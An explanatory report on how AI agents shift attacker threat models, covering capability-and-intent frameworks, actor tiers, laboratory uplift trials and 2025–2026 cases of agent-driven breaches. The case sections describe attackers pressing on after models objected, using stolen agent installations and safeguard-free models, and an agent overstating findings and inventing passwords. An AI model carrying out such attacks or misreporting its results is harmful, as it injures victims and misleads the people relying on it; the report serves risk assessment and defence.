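# Skill, Intent and Access: What Limits Attackers When AI Agents Do the Work

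## How threat models describe an attacker

People can misuse AI models to do harm, for example to break into computer networks or defraud strangers. Companies, governments and independent researchers try to estimate how much of this harm to expect, which depends on the attacker as well as the model. A chatbot answers questions and leaves the person to act on the answers. An AI agent is a model with tools such as a command line or a web browser, and it can itself take a series of actions towards a goal that the person sets. People developed the usual ways of judging misuse with chatbots in mind, and these methods put great weight on the attacker's skill, meaning what a person can do unaided through knowledge, practised technique and judgement.

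Assessors set out their reasoning in a threat model, a structured account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and how likely and how large the harm is. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, use the term for an account of how a capability of an AI system could lead to social harm. They point out that cybersecurity professionals typically use it for a description of the adversaries, attack paths and defences that matter to a given target.

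The two senses of "threat model" differ in where the analysis starts. A hospital's security team starts with its own hospital and considers its patient records, who might want them and how those people could get in. An AI assessor starts with a model that has become good at finding flaws in software, and has to work out who would use it, against whom, how often and at what cost. Unlike the hospital team, the assessor needs to know how many attackers there are in the world, because total harm depends on that number.

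Following draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, Halstead and Righetti specify a threat model by the type of attack, the AI capability that would enable it, the actor and the outcome. Their own model covers worms (malicious programs that spread between machines by themselves) that destroy data on a large scale, and the outcome it considers is economic damage above $1 billion. Such a model estimates a risk but does not set an acceptable level of risk. There is little agreement on what that level should be. California's SB 53 law uses a threshold of $1 billion of economic harm, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could do more than $100 billion of damage.

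Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that AI companies mostly test what a model can do and add safeguards when it crosses a capability threshold, but nobody then measures the risk itself. Test scores don't measure how attackers behave or how well their targets defend themselves.

### Capability, intent and opportunity

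The standard way of describing an attacker comes from military intelligence. In 1958 J. David Singer published "Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma" in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, a paper on Cold War disarmament, and wrote the idea down as a formula:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, identifies Singer's formula as the apparent source of an adage that defence analysts still use. Vandepeer (2011), in *Rethinking threat*, showed that intelligence agencies were already working this way long before Singer described it. NSC-68, the 1950 policy paper that shaped American strategy against the Soviet Union, weighed Soviet intentions and capabilities against American ones.

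Because the model multiplies capability by intent, the threat is zero if either factor is zero, however large the other is. Greenhough notes that the Cold War threat ended because intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell, not because weapons were removed. The effect of changing one factor also depends on the other, so doubling someone's capability doubles the threat only if they have some wish to attack.

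Later writers often add a third factor, opportunity, meaning whether the attacker can reach the target. Detectives use the same three factors, which they call means, motive and opportunity, but mostly to identify a suspect after a crime.

Capability includes skill and resources, which are the money, computing power and time an attacker can use. Intent is the willingness to attempt a given harm if able to. Access means being able to obtain what the attack needs, and it falls partly under capability and partly under opportunity. Equipment, such as materials, infrastructure or a capable model without effective safeguards, counts towards capability. Having a target within reach is opportunity. An office worker with a grudge and a valid password may have more opportunity than a far better hacker on another continent.

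Vandepeer's main criticism of the capability-and-intent model is that it suits states but fits other attackers badly. Vandepeer tested it against the attacks of September 2001, the Bali bombings of 2002 and the London bombings of 2005, and concluded that it is too simple for non-state threats. The same problem arises with AI misuse, where many of the possible attackers are individuals. An analyst watching the Soviet Union knew whose capability and intent to estimate, but an analyst worried about unknown individuals can only estimate what share of a population could carry out an attack and what share of those people would.

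Murray and colleagues, eight of them at the non-profit SaferAI, therefore replace Singer's two factors with four quantities that one can at least try to estimate: the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. In the simplest case, multiplying the four gives the expected harm per year. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 actors each try twice a year, succeed one time in twenty and do $100,000 of damage per success. That makes 2,000 attempts, 100 successes and $10 million of expected harm a year. In the actual method, experts give a range for each factor, and a computer repeatedly draws values from those ranges to produce a spread of possible totals.

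The old categories do not match the new quantities one to one. Skill affects both the chance of success and the number of actors, since people who expect to fail may never start. Intent affects both the number of actors and how often they try. So if the number of attackers rises, an analyst cannot tell from that alone whether more people became able to attack or more became willing.

Adding the factors is sometimes better than multiplying them. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of the AI company Anthropic add up the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the impact to score each actor who misused the company's models. They give the case of an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces dangerous attack code. The user's intent is close to zero, so multiplying would give a risk near zero, yet the company wants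 to know about the case. The three researchers accept the drawback that their score ranks cases for attention and does not predict whether an attack will succeed, so multiplying remains better for forecasting harm.

### Advice and execution

Assessors call what an attacker gains from AI "uplift". There are two kinds. Information uplift comes from a model's explanations and advice, which the attacker must then act on. Execution uplift comes from an AI agent carrying out steps of the attack.

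In a harmless example, a shopkeeper tracks stock with a small program that crashes on the last day of every month. A chatbot explains that the fault probably lies in how the program counts days, and describes how to find and correct it. The shopkeeper still has to open the right file, recognise the faulty line, change it without breaking anything else, and notice if the explanation was wrong. An agent instead reads the files, reproduces the crash, changes the line and runs the program again. If the crash comes back, it tries something else. The shopkeeper now has to want the program fixed (intent), have permission to touch the files (access) and pay for a subscription (resources). This takes very little skill beyond enough judgement to see whether the program now works.

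The two kinds overlap in places. A chatbot that writes out the corrected line for the shopkeeper to paste in has done part of the work. Real misuse can also combine them. Anthropic (2025) described criminals who used agents for "both technical advice and active operational support". But the two kinds still differ in how much of the task the person has to be good at.

Murray and colleagues sort uplift by its effect on the attack. Their "efficacy uplift" is a higher chance of success, "volume uplift" is more attacks, and "target uplift" is the ability to attack bigger or better-defended victims. Advice and execution could each produce any of these. Execution would probably increase volume more than advice would, because the agent's working hours replace the attacker's.

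Uplift figures also depend on the baseline. Murray and colleagues compare attackers who use AI with attackers who make little or no use of it. Halstead and Righetti compare a future with better AI against one in which AI stops improving, so their baseline includes the help existing models already give. A threefold increase in one study therefore measures something different from a threefold increase in the other.

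### Actor tiers

Threat models usually group attackers into actor tiers, which are classes graded by skill, headcount and budget, rather than describing them one by one. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published the best-known scale in this field in 2024. Their paper, *Securing AI Model Weights*, examines how well an AI company must guard a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, against theft. It grades hostile operations into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), also at RAND, applies the scale to the theft of research ideas. Murray and colleagues, as well as Halstead and Righetti, have used it to study misuse.

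The OC levels grade operations. Halstead and Righetti added a second scale, TA1 to TA5, that grades the people or states behind them ("threat actors") by the most demanding operation they can manage. China is a TA5 actor because it can mount an OC5 operation, although most of its operations may be far less demanding. The table shows the scales side by side.

| Level | People and expertise | Time | Budget for the operation | Already in place | Actors with this ceiling | Estimated number |
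|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 / TA1 | One person with some limited professional security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million |
| OC2 / TA2 | One person, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 |
| OC3 / TA3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations | 100–1,000 |
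| OC4 / TA4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state support | Some leading cyber states, such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 |
| OC5 / TA5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access from decades of work | The most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia | About 5 |

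The numbers in the last column come from Halstead and Righetti's pilot survey, which had 17 to 21 respondents per round, and are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. Halstead and Righetti also simplify by treating each state as a single actor and assuming that all actors in a class are equally capable.

Each row combines several attributes of an attacker. Between OC2 and OC3, the team grows from one person to ten, the time from weeks to months and the budget a hundredfold, while expertise and infrastructure also improve. The step from OC1 to OC2 comes closest to a change in skill alone, because the attacker is a single person in both, but the budget still rises tenfold and the time increases from days to weeks. Nevo and colleagues acknowledged that attackers differ in funding, expertise, workforce, prior access and infrastructure, and that they chose to collapse these differences "into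 a single scale". The definitions do not include intent.

OC3 awkwardly groups criminal syndicates with insiders, such as a senior researcher who turns against an employer. An insider may have much less money and expertise than a syndicate but starts with access to sensitive systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat the original reasoning that the two belong together because defending against either takes a comparable investment. That is a good reason for a defender. A company deciding how strong to make its defenses needs to know an attacker's total capability, and it hardly matters whether that comes from talent or money.

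This matters a great deal for forecasting AI misuse, because an agent may give a hobbyist expertise without providing money or a password to the target's network. The hobbyist then fits no row of the table, because the operation may have OC3 technique but only OC1 funding. The definitions leave some room for this, since RAND describes operations "comparable to" the work of a given number of people, rather than operations carried out by that many people. One person with enough help from an agent could then, in principle, run an operation at the level of ten professionals. The first assumption to fail would be that the class of the actor reveals the class of the attack.

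### Why assessments started from skill

When models only gave advice, attackers had to carry it out themselves. A complete beginner might not understand the explanation, or might understand it but miss a wrong step. An expert might already know everything in it. Because the same answer could help one person a lot and another not at all, assessors had to specify the user's skill before they could judge how much a model helped, for example by asking how much a novice could do with its advice.

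Work from before 2025 is best read as history. The Atlantic Council's *Hacking with AI* (2024), for instance, uses phases of an attack and profiles of attackers to break down the question of whether generative AI can help hackers. That division was sensible when a person had to carry out each phase.

Threat models have continued to define attackers by skill even as AI has moved beyond chatbots. For their survey, which ran from July 2025 to January 2026, Halstead and Righetti defined a dangerous level of AI as one that lets 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone and full-time for three months, develop a very powerful type of software exploit. This definition is careful, specifying the headcount, time and success rate as well as the skill level. But it still identifies the attackers by skill, and it doesn't specify whether the model explains the work to the hackers or does it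 for them.

More recent evidence suggests that skill has become a poor guide to how dangerous a person is when using a model. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Analysts' ratings of each actor's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of that actor's risk score (r = 0.28), so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. However, the score measures how worrying the misuse was, not whether an attack worked. The sample also includes only people whom Anthropic caught using the model for malicious work, so it excludes anyone whose lack of skill kept them from trying.

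## When doing the work replaces the skill to do it

People who think AI agents have made expertise less important often say that skill is no longer the "binding constraint" on attacks. A constraint is binding if relaxing it, while the others stay fixed, would make attacks more numerous or more successful. But people use the phrase in at least three ways, and whether the claim about skill is right depends on which one they mean.

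### Three meanings of "binding constraint"

In the strictest sense, the limit on output is the input that is scarcest relative to what is needed. A workshop with 50 bicycle frames and 60 wheels can build only 30 bicycles, and more frames won't help until it buys more wheels.

In a looser sense, the limiting input is the one where a small improvement would add the most. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, reason this way about cyberattacks before AI. There were far more vulnerable companies than trained attackers, so they think it highly likely that the number of trained people directly limited the number of attacks. They don't claim this was the only limit, since arrests also deterred people and well-paid software jobs drew talent away from crime.

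The phrase can also mean the variable that best predicts who succeeds. To predict success, a variable has to differ between people as well as affect the result. Every marathon runner needs oxygen, but oxygen doesn't predict who wins because all the runners breathe the same air. Guru and colleagues found a weak correlation between an actor's skill and the rest of that actor's risk score, which is roughly evidence about how well skill predicts success.

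These meanings differ when an attacker must complete several steps to succeed. The chance of success is then the chance of passing the first step, multiplied by the chance of passing each later step given that the attacker has passed the earlier ones. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* makes this point about a laboratory trial in which participants had to complete all three core tasks to succeed.

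When factors multiply, no single one strictly binds unless it is zero. For example, more skill does not help someone who cannot reach the target at all. Suppose three steps have success chances p₁, p₂ and p₃, so the overall chance is P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃. Raising any of the three raises P, as long as the other two are above zero. A 10% proportional increase in any of them raises P by 10%, but a fixed increase, say 0.1, raises P most at the weakest step, because it is multiplied by the higher chances of the other steps. Comparing their marginal effects therefore depends on whether increases are measured in proportions or in points. In practice, the effort or money each improvement takes also matters.

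"Skill no longer binds" is therefore better read as a claim about prediction. Once people can hand the work to an agent, their skill may be a poor predictor of whether they would succeed. The phrase can't sensibly mean that more skill would be useless, because it would nearly always help a little.

### A three-step example

The numbers here are invented. An attack has three steps, and a novice has a 0.1 chance of completing each one, while an expert has a 0.8 chance. Advice from a chatbot raises the novice's chance to 0.3 per step. If an agent does a step, it has a 0.7 chance of success, no matter who uses the agent. The expert in the table uses neither a chatbot nor an agent.

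| Help the novice gets | Novice's chance | Expert's chance | Expert's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 | 512 times |
| Advice on every step | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 | 0.512 | About 19 times |
| An agent does every step | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343 | 0.512 | About 1.5 times |
| An agent does two steps | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.049 | 0.512 | About 10 times |

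Advice makes the novice 27 times more likely to succeed, but skill remains an excellent predictor of success because the expert is still 19 times more likely to succeed than the novice. When an agent does all the work, the expert is only about 1.5 times more likely to succeed, with a probability of 0.512 compared with the novice's 0.343. Access to the agent then predicts which novices would succeed much better than their training does.

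In the last row, the agent does two of the three steps and raises the novice's chance 49-fold, but an expert working alone is again about ten times likelier to succeed. If the expert also hands those two steps to the agent, the expert's chance is 0.392, exactly eight times the novice's, which is also the ratio between their chances on the one step they still do themselves. When everyone uses the same agent, the expert's advantage comes entirely from the steps left to people, and one hard step is enough to make skill a strong predictor of success again.

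Considering only the scarcest input would hide the agent's effect here. If success depended only on the weakest step, the novice's chance of success would be 0.1 both before and after the agent took over two steps.

The steps of a real attack are rarely equally hard. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, argues that some steps of a cyberattack have always needed rare specialists, and that a model can change the economics of an attack by speeding up those steps alone. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* criticises early evaluations for mainly testing whether a model could carry out a whole intrusion by itself. Suppose an attack has three steps, and a novice has a 0.5 chance of completing each of the first two and a 0.01 chance of completing the third, for 0.0025 overall. An agent that does only the third step, with a 0.7 chance of success, raises the total to 0.175, a seventyfold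 increase. The share of the work an agent does is therefore a poor measure of how much it helps the attacker.

Two of the assumptions favor the novice. Experts can use agents too, and may get more out of them by catching their mistakes. If an expert with an agent reached 0.95 per step, the overall chance would be 0.857, about two and a half times the novice's 0.343. The example also assumes that the agent has an independent 0.7 chance of success on each attempt at a step. The agent might instead always beat 70% of targets and never beat the rest, in which case a novice facing a well-defended target would gain nothing by trying again.

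### What advice did for novices in the laboratory

Biology is a good field for studying the effect of advice, because knowing how to do an experiment is easy to distinguish from doing it. Advice makes a large difference to work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave hard biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. People using mid-2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that had scores from experts working without AI, the novices with AI did better than the experts.

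The pattern is much the same for writing instructions for an experiment. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helped novices do laboratory work. Most of the team were at Active Site, a research non-profit. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks modelling the creation of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers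 turned off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus that cannot replicate (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
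| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, so one or two lucky participants could have changed the order. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance, to 2.62. The participants with AI got further on average, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it.

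The trial was sized on the expectation that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. So few did that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. The result is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect from AI in mid-2025, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials from outside, and earned an hourly wage with a bonus for completing the study. The researchers had therefore largely removed limits on access and resources and given everyone a reason to try, yet about 94% failed. Some of these failures reflect lost persistence, because the main analysis counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. But most people failed because they could not do the work, and advice from the models of that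 summer did not remove that obstacle.

Advice didn't noticeably even out differences between people either. Hong and colleagues analysed subgroups only for the cell-growing task. Higher scores on a test of nonverbal reasoning went with better odds of success to a similar degree in both groups (odds ratios of 1.95 without AI and 1.84 with it), although the second figure could be due to chance. Only people who had grown cells successfully could attempt the virus task, so finishing meant passing the virus task and assembling DNA. If success at those two tasks had been unrelated, multiplying the rates in the table would predict about two finishers in each group. One group had four and the other had five. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that the same people tended to do well at both tasks, as one would expect if individual ability still mattered.

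Researchers now dispute how much of the failure was due to a lack of hands-on skill. A team from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND went back through the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, examines the DNA task, which began with a choice of materials and method that people could work out on a computer. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, and since only 12 succeeded, the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had a plan that could have worked.

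Of the 48 people who failed, 31 were following a plan that could not work, often after wrong advice from a model. Among the 29 with a workable plan, 41% succeeded. Those 29 may have been more able than the rest, so 41% probably overestimates how well novices in general would do with a good plan. The finding still undermines the simplest reading of the trial, that novices knew enough but lacked the hands-on skill, although 17 people did fail with a workable plan. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes in that advice, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to what advice can do now.

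Other laboratory evidence is weaker. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a three-day task to ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. Three of the five using OpenAI's o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. The groups were so small that the difference could easily be luck, and staff helped people who got stuck. The UK's AISI is more confident, concluding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM", as quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. But some of Active Site's novices succeeded without an LLM, so success with one is not by itself evidence of uplift.

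All of these results come from models released before November 2025. One of the Active Site trial's co-authors, writing for the evaluation non-profit METR (2026), proposed repeating such trials about twice a year and noted that companies had launched four new frontier models during this one. The co-author also pointed out that such a trial measures the combined effect of a model's ability and the participants' ability to use it. Many participants used the models poorly; about 40%, for instance, never uploaded a picture of their work.

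Forecasters doubt that even a large gain in novice skill would raise harm in proportion. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a future repeat of the wet lab study found a fivefold uplift, they would expect a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely. This is consistent with other factors limiting novices, and with novices being only one of several possible sources of an outbreak, so that a fivefold increase in their contribution would raise the total by less.

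### The parts of skill

Skill covers several abilities, and whether an agent can replace it depends on which of them an attack needs. Of these, AI is best at supplying knowledge. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so in those cases the novices' involvement lowered the scores. An agent can replace more of the skill than a chatbot can because it applies the knowledge itself, as with the shopkeeper's stock program, and the person doesn't need to learn it.

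Making a biological weapon takes manual skill that a cyberattack doesn't. Murphy and Stone point out that a person can launch a cyberattack from a laptop, whereas a biological weapon requires access to a laboratory. An agent that can type commands can do every physical part of a computer intrusion, but it can't do manual laboratory work such as pipetting.

Even so, technique may not be a strong barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and four SecureBio colleagues grade laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that basic manual technique takes days with supervision and weeks without it, that following a procedure in order and spotting common failures take weeks to months, and that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the foundational skills, which thousands of students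 learn every year. They base their grading mostly on their own laboratory experience, which totals about 60 years. The Active Site trial partly supports them, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells. But it also shows that combining such skills is hard, at least within eight weeks.

Noticing errors may be the most important part of the skill, because a person who can tell when something has gone wrong can often ask for help. Many software errors are obvious because the program crashes or the login fails, and an agent can read the message and try again. In a lab, a failed experiment may just look like a cloudy dish. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes ambiguous images and conflicting observations as part of ordinary laboratory work. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a model's wrong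 answer or to ask the right follow-up question.

The evidence on whether AI can fill this gap is mixed. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that the best models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot experiments. But troubleshooting starts after someone has noticed a problem. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of real laboratory projects up to a decision point and asked them to commit to the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 met about 41% of the criteria. The reference answers and grading criteria came from what the laboratory had actually decided, so a sensible alternative could lose marks. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint showed that they had the necessary knowledge. In that situation, an expert who can supply the hint still has an advantage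 over a novice.

Choosing targets used to need human judgement too. Murphy and Stone describe earlier research in which attackers picked victims whose compromise was likely to be profitable. An agent can supply some of this judgement by gathering and comparing information about possible victims. The judgement also matters less when attackers can easily make many attempts, because they no longer depend on choosing one target well. Irregular gives the related example of a 50-person software company that escapes expert attackers mainly because they have better uses for their time. If expert time stops being scarce, being an unattractive target offers less protection.

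It is much less clear whether agents help people avoid detection. Murphy and Stone write that investigators have traced many cyberattacks through the attackers' personal habits, such as a recognisable way of writing attack code. An agent might leave fewer of its user's habits in the work. But an agent hosted by an AI company creates a record of the user's requests, and records of that kind led to the bans on the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied. Avoiding capture also requires restraint, such as knowing when to stop, and a novice may not realise that an agent has done something conspicuous.

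Only some attackers need to turn success into gain. A thief who has copied a company's files still has to find a buyer or extract a ransom, then collect the money without being caught. An agent can write the messages, but receiving the money depends on accounts and intermediaries, which are closer to access than to skill. Someone who only wants to wreck the company's systems can skip this part. What attackers want therefore affects how much skill they need. An agent that does everything up to and including the break-in might leave a vandal with no difficult steps and a would-be extortionist with one, as in the last row of the table of invented numbers.

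### Hiring skill

People with enough money and the right contacts have never needed the skill to commit a crime themselves, because they could pay someone who had it. The head of a criminal group, for example, doesn't have to know how to break into a network. For these people, personal skill was already a poor predictor of success. Using an AI agent is like hiring a contractor in that respect.

The supply of contractors was limited, though. Murphy and Stone cite a study of Conti, a successful ransomware group that had money to spend but apparently still had open jobs that required a lot of knowledge and training. They take this as a sign that more staff would have allowed more attacks. They also cite 2017 research in which people who found software flaws stayed useful for only about three years on average, and took about three weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack. Such people take a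 long time to train, and legitimate employers compete for them.

An agent eases this shortage because many customers can use copies of the same model at once. Supply then depends on computing power and access to the model rather than on how many people have spent years learning the trade. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to sharply cut the cost of each additional attack, which would bring in customers who could not afford a specialist.

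Using an agent also carries different risks from hiring a person. A human contractor can refuse the job, disappear with the money, blackmail the client or talk to the police, and may be an undercover police officer. A commercial AI model may also refuse, and the company behind it may notice the request and close the account or report it. But UK AISI found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, and 89.6% of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information. If someone runs an openly available model on their own computer with its safeguards removed, there is no contractor or company to report them.

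Someone who uses an agent, like someone who hires a hacker, still has to want the attack and have some way of reaching the target, and can still go to prison for it. Both also have trouble judging the work if they know nothing about it. A novice may pay a bad hacker for an attack that never had a chance. An agent has no motive to cheat its user, but its work can still be wrong, and a novice may rely on it anyway, as the people with unworkable plans did in the Active Site trial.

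Wealthy people have always been able to pay for crimes, and most never do, so perhaps lack of skill never prevented many attacks. This is a good reason not to assume that everyone who becomes able to attack will do so. It is weaker evidence that easier access to skill will change little, because hiring a criminal is dangerous. Some people who wanted an attack may have given up because they knew nobody they could trust to carry it out, and an agent removes that obstacle. The argument also covers only people with money. An angry teenager or a small-time fraudster could never have hired ten professionals, so the behaviour of the rich is little guide to what such people would do with an agent that did the work for them.

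## Attacks by people with little skill: the cases of 2025 and 2026

Until 2025 nobody had much evidence of what a small-time criminal would do with an agent. Since then investigators have published detailed accounts of attacks in which agents did most of the work, and several draw on the attackers' own exchanges with the models. Only some of these cases are good evidence about unskilled people, because the attackers range from a Chinese state group to a man who also had his hacking agent edit his CV. Even so, people often cite the attacks together as proof that hacking no longer takes skill.

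### The campaigns of 2025

In the best-known case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal organisations' data and threatened to publish it unless they paid. The attacker may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The agent looked for ways in, moved through the victims' networks, and copied and sorted their files. It then analysed each victim's finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000, but Anthropic did not report that anyone paid.

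Anthropic concluded that the complexity of an attack no longer shows how sophisticated the attacker is. This case is only weak evidence for that, because the attacker had given Claude a written guide with detailed methods, a routine for each new network and rules for ranking targets. A beginner would have struggled to write such a guide, although a model might have helped. Claude made many tactical decisions that the guide left open, but Anthropic later wrote that people had stayed closely involved in directing the operation. The case is good evidence that one person with an agent can do a team's work, but that person may still need hacking skills.

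Two other cases in the August collection are better evidence that the attackers lacked skill. In one, a seller based in the UK offered ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not write the encryption or fix faults without Claude. In the other, North Korean operatives used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at Western companies under false identities. Anthropic found that they apparently could not write code without it. Its simulated examples of their questions include how to use Outlook and what a smiley face means. North Korea used to train such workers for years, which probably limited how many it could send out.

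In both cases Anthropic inferred the lack of skill from what people asked the model to do. That inference can be wrong, because experts also ask models to write code they could write themselves. The same collection describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well and still relied heavily on Claude to write the code. A programmer asking how to use Outlook is stronger evidence of low skill, because an expert would have little reason to ask.

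Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published in November, describes a spying operation in which the agent did a larger share of the work. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of break-ins. Anthropic estimated from the speed and volume of requests that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, and they approved each move from scouting a target to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final selection of data to take. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

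Those few minutes mattered because someone had to check Claude's results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, for instance reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic's Klein told CyberScoop that the work would have taken a team of about ten without Claude, but still needed a human.

Anthropic judged that these attackers were not novices, based on their money, their professional coordination and the system they had built to divide the work among many copies of Claude. It also argued that less experienced groups might now be able to run attacks on this scale. In November 2025 that was a forecast, since no such group had been involved in the operation.

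### The man who entered 14 companies

The most direct evidence about an unskilled attacker comes from *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026 by the malware research group OALABS. The attacker installed Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex on a server he had broken into, and ran further attacks from it. The server's owner noticed, copied his entire working folder and passed it to OALABS. The folder held records of breaches at 14 or more companies and more than 1,000 sessions, including his instructions and the models' written reasoning.

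The attacker's instructions were often little more than a target and a request to look into it. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), Claude then found what the target had exposed to the internet, identified likely flaws, wrote code to exploit them, checked that it had got in and collected data. After each success, it wrote a report that estimated the data's value in dollars. The attacker still had to pick targets, run the servers and keep going when a model objected, which happened only ten times in all the sessions.

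He apparently did not pay for Claude either. The installation had belonged to a software developer whose server was compromised in early February 2026, and two weeks later a copy was running on a machine the attacker controlled. His folder also held other stolen installations, so OALABS suspects that he stole them routinely. Most of the models' objections came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. He eventually got a list of options, but the logs contain no confirmation that he made any money.

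He also gave away his identity by asking Claude to help with his CV, which contained his full name, location and education. He later confirmed his home internet address while checking whether someone had hacked one of his own machines. OALABS believes he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

OALABS inferred his lack of skill from his vague instructions and how much Claude had to fill in. An expert in a hurry also gives vague instructions, but haste is a much less likely explanation for a thousand sessions of them. His carelessness about his identity is weak evidence that he couldn't break into a network, because that takes a different ability. He could also manage remote servers and move software between them, so he was not a complete beginner. He seems to have been near the bottom of the OC scale and to have got results well above that level, using models at least a generation behind the best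 available.

### Free tools and attacks in bulk

By autumn 2026 an attacker no longer had to build a system like the Chinese group's, because free programs could organise a team of agents. Sabin (2026), in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*, explains how criminals use two of these programs, Cairn and ARTEX. The user enters a target and an objective. The agents make a plan, look for weaknesses, share what they find and try something else when an attempt fails. Cairn's developer denies having designed it for hacking.

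Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found about two dozen copies of Cairn that people were using for attacks and had left open to the internet, which let him watch them work. A Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), described the busiest operator, a Chinese-speaking hacker. Starting on 25 September, the hacker used instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters to set agents on online shops in the US, Canada, Australia and Japan. By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, typically after about 23 hours of work on each. Fagerland estimated that the models had cost about $5,000, or $50 per break-in.

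The attacks succeeded on roughly one site in twelve, at about $4 for each site tried, which is low enough that the failures hardly matter. The $50 covers only the use of the models, not servers or the operator's time. A break-in also does not always lead to theft, and Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. The manufacturer Deere said it had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information, and SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the hack had affected only a separate site with product support information.

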